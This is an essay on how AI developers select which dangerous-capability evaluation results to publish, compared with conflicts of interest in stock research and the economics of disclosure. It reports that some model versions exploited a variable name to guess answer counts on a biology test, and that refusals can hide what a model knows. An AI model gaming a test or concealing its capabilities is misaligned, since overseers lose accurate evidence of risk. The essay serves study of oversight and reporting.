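# Selective publication of dangerous capability evaluations, and what the regulation of stock analysts teaches about it

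## How AI evaluations and stock research are produced, and where bias can enter

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. The developer usually runs them and mostly decides how much of the results the public sees. If that decision depends on what the results show, publication is selective, and readers see only the evidence chosen by a company with a product to sell.

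Stock research had a similar problem around 2000. Investment banks employed analysts who told the public which shares to buy, while other departments of the same banks sought business from the companies that issued those shares. From 2002, American regulators introduced disclosure rules and made banks separate research from investment banking, most famously in the Global Settlement, a 2003 agreement with large US investment banks. Economists have since measured the effects of those rules. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI, so the stock research case is worth studying closely.

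### Testing a model

Some evaluations are multiple-choice exams. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one with 60 questions, built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, on the hands-on laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need and could not easily look up. Other evaluations take more work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes a test in which experts in biological and chemical defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Developers also run uplift trials, experiments that measure how much better people do at a task when they have the model.

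Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. Outside evaluators do some of the rest, often on a tight schedule. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates: access on 26 October, launch-candidate versions on 6 November, final report on 13 November and public release on 17 November. SecureBio reported that, with the biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. OpenAI responded by supplying a version that refused all of them.

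Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated tries. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that testers didn't try hard enough, which is why OpenAI calls its own results "a lower bound". Refusals can also lower scores, because developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests, so a model may know an answer and not give it. Testers can address this by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks that training, or by adjusting the score.

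On the 60-question exam, the adjustment moved GPT-6 Astra from below OpenAI's 80% expert benchmark to above it. The model scored 63.33%, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, a difference of 16 questions. OpenAI's reasoning seems sound, since for safety purposes it is better to overestimate the model than to underestimate it, and it published both scores. If it had published only one, that choice would have determined whether the model appeared to beat the benchmark.

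Developers use results from individual tests to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Critical means, roughly, that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a human. Anthropic draws a similar line between CB-1 (significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training) and CB-2 (a working substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons). No formula converts test scores into a decision about the threshold. GPT-6 Astra beat the expert benchmark on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level, or two without the adjustment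 for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

A developer has a commercial stake in the results of its own tests, because a high risk rating can delay a model's release and limit who may use its abilities. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach this level, and later that it did. In the weeks before the final judgment, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities at launch, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By November, OpenAI had rated Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement and for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI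 Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

The public learns the results mainly from the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety testing of a model (some companies call it a model card or model report). At Anthropic, staff test several snapshots of a model during training, weigh the results together with expert and outside assessments, decide on a risk level, and publish a system card when the model is released. The company also publishes a longer risk report covering all of its models, on a separate schedule and with some material removed.

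Developers sometimes disclose an alarming result before they publish the system card. After expert assessments and a few days of internal tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded one night that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", and it told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Confirmation followed on 1 September 2026 and the system card on 3 September. This case shows that developers do not bury every alarming result. But the disclosure was not purely against OpenAI's interest, since a company that sells coding tools may not mind customers hearing that its model is exceptionally good with code. A developer's incentives therefore need not always favour a low score.

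### Rating a stock

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker, follows a group of companies, and publishes earnings forecasts and recommendations to buy, hold or sell their shares. The firm's brokerage clients read this research and trade on it.

The same bank often has an investment banking department, whose customers are the companies its analysts cover. When a company wants to raise money by issuing shares, the department underwrites the issue, which means it finds buyers and usually takes on some of the risk in return for a fee. It also earns fees for advising on mergers. The executives who choose the bank care what its analyst writes about their company, because a good rating helps sell the shares, so a bank with a harsh analyst may lose the next deal to a competitor. Investors want honest research but do not pay these fees. An analyst whose bank has investment banking business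 with the company under review is called an affiliated analyst. The conflict of interest is strongest for affiliated analysts, but a bank that only hopes to win the business has much the same reason to publish favorable research.

The best-known example came from Merrill Lynch, one of the largest American brokerage houses. On 8 April 2002, New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer announced that an investigation had found a "major breakdown" in the supposed separation between the firm's bankers and its researchers, according to CNN/Money's *Merrill ordered to reform ratings* (2002). His evidence was internal emails from the internet research team under Henry Blodget, a celebrity of the stock boom. The team had written scornfully about stocks it was rating most highly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brokers May Face More Suits Amid Probe*.

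A year later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, brought its own case and quoted some of the emails in *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003). On the day Merrill began to cover GoTo.com, an internet company, a client asked Blodget what was interesting about it "except banking fees????" Blodget replied, "nothin." A junior analyst working on the same report had written that there was "no reason to own now". Blodget called another company, InfoSpace, a "powder keg". Merrill's published research included none of these opinions. The SEC also alleged that Merrill's bankers had influenced which companies the analysts covered and how they rated them, and that analysts' pay depended in part on the banking revenue they helped bring in.

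In mid-April, Merrill said it was "outraged" that it had had no chance to contest the charges (CNN/Money, 2002). By the end of the month, its chief executive, David Komansky, had apologised for emails that fell "far short of our professional standards" (CNN/Money, 2002). The firm paid $100 million in penalties, and Blodget paid $4 million and accepted a permanent bar from the industry. Both settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its allegations, so no trial tested them. Investigators had picked the emails from one team at one bank, so they are poor evidence of how common the practice was. They are still useful because readers can compare an analyst's private opinion of a stock with the opinion the firm was publishing. Readers of a system card normally have no private record to compare it with.

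Merrill's analysts rated the bank's customers, whereas an AI developer rates its own product. The developer's conflict of interest is more direct, but it is also easier to see, because readers of a system card know that the developer wrote it, while many small investors in 2000 probably thought star analysts were on their side.

### Four points of selection

A company makes several decisions before anyone outside it reads an evaluation result. Four of them matter here, and each has a counterpart in stock research.

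Selection can begin with which tests the developer runs. Anthropic may skip costly work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, on the ground that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. OpenAI is retiring two of its biology tests and bringing in three new ones. Both practices are reasonable. Tests do wear out, and in one of the retired ones some versions of the model had picked up a hint about the number of right answers from the name of a variable. But the company that chooses the tests also chooses what it might find out. Even the format matters, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, show with a virology test. OpenAI used a version with a single correct choice per question, and its o3 model tied with the older o1 at 59%. SecureBio later gave both models the harder version,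 in which they had to find every correct statement, and o3 led by 44% to 35%. (SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report had come out, so this was hardly evasion.)

Analysts make a similar decision when they choose which companies to cover. An analyst can avoid calling a company weak by not covering it, and the SEC alleged that bankers at Merrill influenced that choice.

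The score also depends on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to draw out what the model can do. A developer that stops after a few prompts will get a lower score than one that spends a month on tools and extra training, and both can truthfully report what they saw. Outsiders have trouble telling the difference. None of the three system cards from spring 2025 that Reed and colleagues examined fully described the elicitation. It also matters who does the elicitation. OpenAI suggested ways for SecureBio to get the most out of GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio kept control of the method.

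The closest parallel in stock research is the analyst's forecast. There is no correct degree of optimism about next year's sales, which leaves room for pressure. GoTo.com's head of corporate development complained by email that Merrill's first projections were "ridiculous and totally frustrating". The analysts had tentatively projected a profit in the first quarter of 2003, but the published report then moved it to sometime in 2002, according to an affidavit quoted in the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Overture's 'Victim' Role in Merrill Controversy Open to Interpretation*. A shift of a few months looks harmless, and no reader could have spotted it without the earlier draft.

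Selection enters most obviously when the developer decides which results to publish. It may withhold a whole test, a single score or the details that would let others check it. Some withholding is plainly right, since a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would be dangerous. But readers cannot tell whether something was left out for safety or convenience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) at least has a section on the scope of its redactions and another on unreleased models, which a system that issues a card with each release would otherwise miss.

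Analysts faced the same choice about which opinions to issue. *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) used ratings going back to 1995 and found that sell recommendations were virtually absent before the new rules. Analysts covered thousands of companies and probably thought many more of them were overpriced than their ratings indicated.

Finally, bias can enter through how a developer describes the results it publishes. A score means little without something to compare it with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the others, although the experts had faced a harder version of one test. Developers also have discretion in interpreting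 scores. A Mythos 5.1 variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those may be good reasons, but they are the company's own.

In stock research, the description is the rating's label. Brokers commonly rated stocks with poor prospects "hold", and Madureira found that share prices reacted to those ratings as bad news. Professional investors had evidently learned to read "hold" as a negative rating, but a small investor who took the word literally would have kept the stock.

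The evidence on whether AI developers' reports are skewed at any of these points is mixed. Distinguishing the points is still useful, because a rule can address one and miss another. For example, an order to publish every result does nothing about a test that nobody ran. There are three competing views on what to do. One is that developers should decide what to publish, because they know best which details are dangerous and can change their reporting as fast as the tests change. Another is that there should be mandated disclosure, meaning rules that require developers to disclose certain results and conflicts of interest to the public or to a regulator. The third is that disclosure comes too late if a conflicted tester has already shaped the result, so there should be research separation, which cuts the ties of pay, supervision and contact between the people who evaluate a model and the people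 who profit from it.

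## The case for letting developers decide what to publish

People who want to let developers decide what to publish argue that a ban on false statements is enough, because a company that hides a result suffers for it anyway. They add that a duty to publish could do harm, for instance by making companies test less or by giving attackers useful results.

In politics, the view that developers should decide what to publish usually comes as part of a wider objection to regulation. President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government, and President Trump revoked that order on returning to office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. In March, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, with relief from state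 laws. Later that year, two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against California's disclosure bill, though developers do not all agree, and Anthropic endorsed it. None of this is much of an argument about evaluation results in particular. Economists have made better arguments.

### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose a shop sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie but can stay silent or say something vague, such as "at least six". Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that sensible buyers would take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven, and would take silence to mean the box was empty. The economist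 Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

The same argument applies to safety tests. Suppose each developer's model has a safety score from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (harmless), with all scores equally likely. Each developer wants readers to think its score is high. Readers believe any published score, and they assume that a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers.

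If nobody published, readers would assume every model scores 0.5, so every developer with a score above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones have scores between 0 and 0.5, and readers assume they score 0.25. Now the developers between 0.25 and 0.5 want to publish too, which lowers the average score of those still silent to 0.125. After ten rounds of this process, which economists call unravelling, only developers with scores below 0.001 are still silent. The rounds need not play out over time, because readers who can follow the reasoning will assume a score of 0 as soon as a developer doesn't publish.

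Grossman asked what a disclosure law adds to a law against lying. In his model it adds nothing, even if the seller is a monopolist, which is a strong argument for letting developers decide what to publish. By the same reasoning, if a developer reveals only that its AI model scored below some danger threshold, readers should assume that it scored just below.

The result depends on several assumptions, most of which Grossman stated openly. Disclosure must cost nothing, and outsiders must be able to check what is disclosed. They can check a diamond's weight, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A score in a system card falls somewhere in between. Outsiders could check it if they had the model, the questions and the same tools, but they usually lack at least one of these.

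The argument also assumes that buyers bear the loss from whatever the seller hides. The person who buys the apples also eats them, and therefore pays less for a box that might be empty. But a company that buys an AI model to write code bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to make a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay less when the developer is silent about biology, even if it understands what the silence implies. This is probably the most serious problem with applying the argument to dangerous capabilities. Governments do care about the pathogen, but their main way of punishing silence is to make rules, which the argument was meant to show are unnecessary.

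### When readers don't know whether there is a result

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but readers of a system card often can't tell whether a developer ran a given test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the business. Managers can do this because investors can't be sure they have anything to release, so their silence could always have an innocent reason.

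The safety scores show how much this matters. Let readers believe that a result exists with probability p, and let them be right about that on average. Developers without a result have to stay silent. Developers with a result stay silent if their score is below some level t, and publish otherwise. Readers who meet silence therefore face a mixture of two groups:

- developers with no result, who make up a share 1 − p of all developers and whose models would score 0.5 on average
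- developers hiding a result, who make up a share p × t of all developers and whose models score t/2 on average

The average score behind a silence is the weighted average of the two. A developer whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it t, and keeping quiet, which earns it that average. So

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / (1 − p + pt)

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

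t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Probability that a result exists (p) | Developers hide scores below (t) | Share of silent developers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | nobody gains by hiding |

Because all scores are equally likely, t is also the share of existing results that developers hide. At p = 0.5, they hide the worst 41%. Readers are right on average because they mark down every silent developer, but they give a developer that hides a score of 0.05 the same 0.41 as an honest developer that never ran the test. Because of the square root, even slight doubt that a result exists lets developers hide a much larger share of results. If readers are 99% sure that one exists, developers can still hide the worst 9%.

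The case for discretion is much stronger for some tests than for others. If a leading developer released a new model without mentioning biology, readers would be almost certain that it had run biology tests and would conclude that the results were bad. They would conclude very little from silence about an unusual experiment, or about a model that the company never released.

Readers could therefore learn more from a developer's silence if they knew which tests it had run, even if they saw no scores. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found something similar in a later model: the more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the less the firm can withhold. Obstacles other than doubt about whether a result exists can also stop the unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) represents the various obstacles as a single disclosure cost,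 which the company can see and its audience can't, and derives the conditions under which full disclosure still occurs. When a developer cites security, outsiders can't tell whether it faces a real cost of this kind or is inventing one.

### Whether people assume the worst

This argument assumes that readers treat silence with a good deal of suspicion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested that assumption with a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either report it truthfully or leave the message blank. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. Unlike in Dye's model, everyone knew that the sender had a number, so theory predicts complete unravelling. Senders with a 2 or more should report it, and receivers should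 take a blank message to mean 1.

Senders reported high numbers but withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of blank messages. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 when they see a blank, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by withholding it. The withheld numbers then average 1.5, so the receivers' guess is a full point too high.

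A defender of discretion can answer that professionals read system cards more carefully than volunteers play laboratory games. This is possible, because Jin and colleagues found the excess trust when players did not get repeated feedback, so practice may correct it. But while investors get feedback every time a company reports its earnings, someone who trusts a developer too much when a biology score is missing will probably never find out. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which applies the theory to the sale of AI systems, treats incomplete unravelling as normal, with sellers promoting good benchmark results and saying less about limitations and safety risks.

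The inference argument alone therefore doesn't justify leaving everything to developers. It does show that a developer loses something by hiding the result of a well-known test, and loses more when more readers are suspicious.

### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

If a company has to publish whatever it finds, it may prefer not to look, because it can't be made to disclose what it doesn't know. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analyze this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* for firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are.

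When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that runs a test can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one, so it risks only the price of the test. It also has a second reason to test, because customers suspect silent firms of hiding something. A duty to disclose removes both incentives, because the firm must publish bad results and customers take silence to mean that it has no result, rather than that it is hiding one.

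The safety scores from before can put a size on the effect. Take p = 0.5, so that readers give silent developers 0.41. A developer that tests will end up with its own score or 0.41, whichever is higher, and that comes to 0.59 on average. A developer that doesn't test gets 0.41. The test is worth 0.17 to it. Under a duty to disclose, a developer that tests gets 0.5 on average, and one that doesn't test gets 0.5 as well, so the test is worth nothing. (In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model it keeps some value, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price.)

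Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Once firms have information, a duty to disclose it is better for consumers. But firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, and the extra favorable results they publish may be worth more than the unfavorable results they withhold.

That conclusion depends on conditions, several of which fit AI badly. The extra testing helps because more people buy products that turn out to be safer than they thought. For dangerous capabilities, the valuable results are the bad ones, which stay hidden under voluntary disclosure. The conclusion also fails if firms are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Customers then expect compensation and don't need the information, so voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same result. No AI company could pay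 for a pandemic, so the choice between voluntary and mandatory disclosure still matters for AI.

The most important condition is that the government can't control the testing itself. Polinsky and Shavell say that if it could do so perfectly, requiring disclosure would be desirable, but they doubt that regulators know enough. They give the example of American bicycle rules, which make manufacturers test the brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier rider, and require no test of how long the brake cables last. A required test sets a minimum, so a company that is afraid of its own results can run that test and no others.

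The earlier literature gives discretion only qualified support. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, agreed that voluntary disclosure encourages people to gather information, but thought it encourages them too much. The article found compulsory disclosure desirable for sellers, a group that includes AI developers, and concluded that only buyers might need the freedom to keep silent. However, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that this result depends on sellers knowing no more than buyers before they investigate. If sellers start out better informed, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome, and voluntary disclosure can do better under certain conditions. This seems to be the relevant case, because developers usually have a fair idea of what a model can do before anyone runs the formal tests.

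Private testing can make people safer even if no one outside the developer learns the result, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability can add safeguards before release. If fear of publicity stopped it from looking, everyone would be less safe. This seems to be the best version of the argument, but it is limited because developers have other reasons to test. They need to know what they are selling, and they have promised to compare their models with capability thresholds. A duty to publish is unlikely to make a large developer give up a cheap multiple-choice exam. It is more likely to affect expensive and optional work, such as uplift trials or another month of elicitation, and outsiders would hardly notice if elicitation were weaker.

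We don't know how large the effect would be. These are theoretical models, and nobody has measured how a duty to disclose affects AI testing.

### Attackers and competitors

Hardly anyone disputes that publishing some results helps people who want to do harm. Examples include details of how a model helped with a pathogen and unrepaired flaws in common software.

Developers can warn of a danger without publishing the dangerous details. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in April 2026. The company announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model, started a programme to help defenders, and sent the details of unrepaired flaws through confidential channels. The security argument therefore justifies withholding details, but rarely the existence of a danger.

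Competition is a harder problem, because even a warning without details can give competitors sensitive information. Competitors also learned from Anthropic's announcement that the company had a model able to find such flaws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported that it once began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of progress elsewhere, so developers do react to news about each other.

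Ding models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous ability and can warn the public. The warning lets defenders prepare, which makes an accident less likely. But a rival may take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely. Laboratories that really are ahead lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. In one example, advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings and the others report 28%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Ding chose these numbers for illustration, so the direction of the effects matters more than their size.

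One model favours leaving the decision to developers. If a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the total risk, because it wouldn't otherwise accept the drawbacks of issuing them. This can fail if someone else rewards laboratories for warning, because too large a reward leads them to issue warnings that speed up rivals more than they help defenders. But the model also implies that laboratories left alone may warn too rarely, since they ignore the harm that an accident does to everyone else.

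Ding responds to the competition problem by proposing a confidential channel to defenders that the rival can't see. When laboratories in the example can choose between that channel and a public warning, the rival speeds up after just 8% of public warnings. Advanced laboratories now report 31% of their dangerous findings, and the others report 33%. The reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

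Ding doesn't calculate the effect of compulsory reporting in this example, but it can be calculated from the same numbers. If laboratories had to publish every dangerous finding, the rival would speed up each time, and the risk of an accident would be 0.2 percentage points higher than with no reporting. If they had to report every finding through the confidential channel, and nothing leaked, the risk would fall by 0.4 points. The voluntary system with both channels reduces it by 0.16 points. The competition argument therefore counts against compulsory publication, but not against compulsory reporting to a government agency. Ding suggests combining voluntary public warnings with compulsory confidential records of evaluations, so that an overseer can see what companies leave out.

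*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive commercially sensitive information, such as training methods and plans for new models. Safety test results and evidence of dangerous abilities would go to governments, independent experts and other developers, though a developer would have to share its own reports to receive anyone else's. Two of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal had some support within the industry.

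Some information falls on both sides of this division. Kolt and colleagues admit that a description of the latest alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends) is both safety information and a trade secret. The plan would also be demanding for governments, which would need the technical skill to understand the reports and the security to keep them from leaking. If a government can't keep secrets, developers have good reason to object to telling it everything.

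Some confidential sharing already happens. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing tests of the company's systems by the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute, and praises the two government bodies' expertise in national security. Defenders of discretion think this shows that cooperation doesn't need a law. But a company that cooperates voluntarily can also stop, and it would be most tempted to when the results were worst.

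### Reputation and changing methods

The seller in Grossman's model never meets the same buyer twice. Grossman left reputation out to examine the case in which the temptation to mislead is greatest. AI developers sell to the same customers year after year and hope to be on good terms with regulators, so they have more to lose by misleading them than the apple seller does.

The available evidence does not suggest that users do much to enforce careful documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models for anyone to download and run. Of these, 498 had a model card, which on Hugging Face is a general description of the model with an optional section on risks. Only 376 had anything specific to safety. If users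 rewarded careful documentation, one would expect the more popular models to have more of it, but popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, and which company had made the model was a better predictor.

This test is crude because Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords, which is a poor measure of quality, and because people who download free models may care less about safety than a bank or a ministry does. Still, it is hard to see how a developer's reputation could suffer from hiding a result that nobody knows about. Merrill Lynch also had a famous name to protect, and the public learned that its analysts despised the stocks they recommended because an attorney general had the power to obtain their emails.

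The argument from changing methods is stronger. Tests become less informative over time, so a law that named particular ones could force companies to keep publishing meaningless scores. Scores can mislead even when everyone is honest. Anthropic's *Evaluating AI systems*, a post from 2023, describes models that did very well on a test for social bias because they weren't really answering the questions. The results were "technically unbiased" but, in the company's words, "completely useless". If the law had required that test, regulators would have kept collecting useless scores until it was changed. Anthropic also found problems with evaluation suites that outsiders had built to suit every model.

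But a rule need not name any tests. It could require developers to report the results of whatever dangerous capability evaluations they ran, along with the methods. Biden's order was loose in this way. It called for information on training and the results of safety tests, and according to Kolt and colleagues it left the precise contents of the reports to later policy. They expect that officials will have to keep revising such rules as methods change, which takes money and skilled staff. A rule that names no tests would stay useful for longer, but it would let the developer choose the tests and how much effort to put into them.

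## The case for compulsory disclosure

Supporters of compulsory disclosure doubt that market pressure will make developers publish the results that matter most, so they want rules that require disclosure. Because a rule that names particular tests soon goes out of date, the usual approach is to specify what a developer must reveal about every test it runs.

### What a fuller report would show

STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria after taking advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A grader awards one point, half a point or nothing for each. The criteria cover six subjects:

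- the threat: what danger the test relates to, which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and an example question
- the test itself: how many questions it has, what type they are, and who wrote and checked the grading rules
- elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and computing time
- the model's performance: its average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
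- a comparison: how human experts did, who they were and how the testers motivated them, or why there is no human score
- the conclusion: what the developer decided, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed

McCaslin and colleagues use an imaginary AI model to show why developers should report results under other conditions. The model averages 47.3% in the standard setup, but 63.7% with extra tools, more time and the best of five attempts. A developer could truthfully publish either number. Under STREAM, it must report any major variations it tried or state that it tried none. In Dye's model, a firm can withhold bad news because its silence might mean only that it has nothing to disclose. STREAM removes that explanation, because a developer could hide a major variation only by falsely stating that it had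 tried none.

But this works only for tests that appear in the report. STREAM applies to one evaluation at a time, so a developer loses no points for leaving out a whole test. It also measures the quality of reporting, not testing, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score) and isn't sufficient for uplift trials.

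Readers may also want to know who did the testing and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting this, which a developer could add to a system card. It covers the evaluators' identity and expertise, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The evaluators should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

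Existing reports covered payment and access worst. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on several items, each from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for explaining what was tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how evaluators were chosen and paid. These grades measure only openness, so a report that disclosed having no outside review, and explained why, could get full marks for that item. Audit cards are the closest AI proposal to the rules that made stock analysts reveal their banks' ties to the companies they rated. Both disclose a conflict of interest without removing it.

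A model's refusals can hide what it knows, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should have to test models both with and without safeguards, and report both results. The result without safeguards shows how much harm could follow if someone steals the model or tricks it into answering, while the result with safeguards shows how likely an ordinary user is to get dangerous help. A capable model that refuses reliably may be safe to offer through a website the developer controls, but releasing it for anyone to download would be reckless.

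Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI demonstrated the idea on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

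| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The knowledge test alone would make GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous, and the compliance test alone would make o1 look like Gemini. The compliance rates are rough because they are based on only 39 requests, but the gap between 50% and 15% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, calls the cut-offs used to separate safe from unsafe models arbitrary. The exercise shows why both tests are useful, but it provides little evidence about whether any of the four models was safe.

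One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't help with weapons at all, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the next model may be able to help, so it would be good to know beforehand whether the safeguards work. That seems right, but it supports testing the safeguards more than it supports publishing the results.

### Evidence as well as verdicts

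A developer could fill in every one of these forms and still ask readers to trust its judgment on the hardest questions. Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI companies from outside, objects to this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), which concerns the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Many people were then discussing how outside evaluators could verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. The evidence itself is missing, Cotra argues, and both companies and outside investigators should publish as much of it as they can.

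Cotra gives three reasons. Companies would learn in detail how their competitors handle problems such as monitoring. Legal and social obstacles mean they can't easily find this out in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could help set safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated properly, so a company could hire a friendly evaluator.

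The first reason conflicts with Ding's model, in which a developer's public warning makes a rival speed up. But the two concern partly different information, since Ding's rival learns that someone else is ahead, while Cotra wants companies to learn how others keep their models under control. It may be hard to publish control methods without revealing who is ahead, because a detailed account of how a company monitors a model will probably show what the model can do.

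Cotra describes a scientific norm and doesn't propose a law. She also admits that full openness is impossible, because investigators have limited time and companies need to protect trade secrets. When the evaluation organisation METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Even so, Cotra believes a careful reader's interpretation of that report is "about as good as mine". A law could hardly hold every report to this standard, but it could require developers to hand over samples of raw evidence, as the European rules described below do.

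### Announcing tests in advance

None of these proposals deals fully with tests that a developer runs but does not report. Medicine addresses the same problem by requiring researchers to enter a trial in a public register before they enrol patients, and to name its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. The entry shows that the trial exists, even if nobody publishes the results. It also makes it harder for the researchers to choose the outcome afterwards.

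The second function matters because trials measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. Suppose a useless drug is tested on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one will look like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so researchers who can choose their main outcome at the end will usually be able to report a success.

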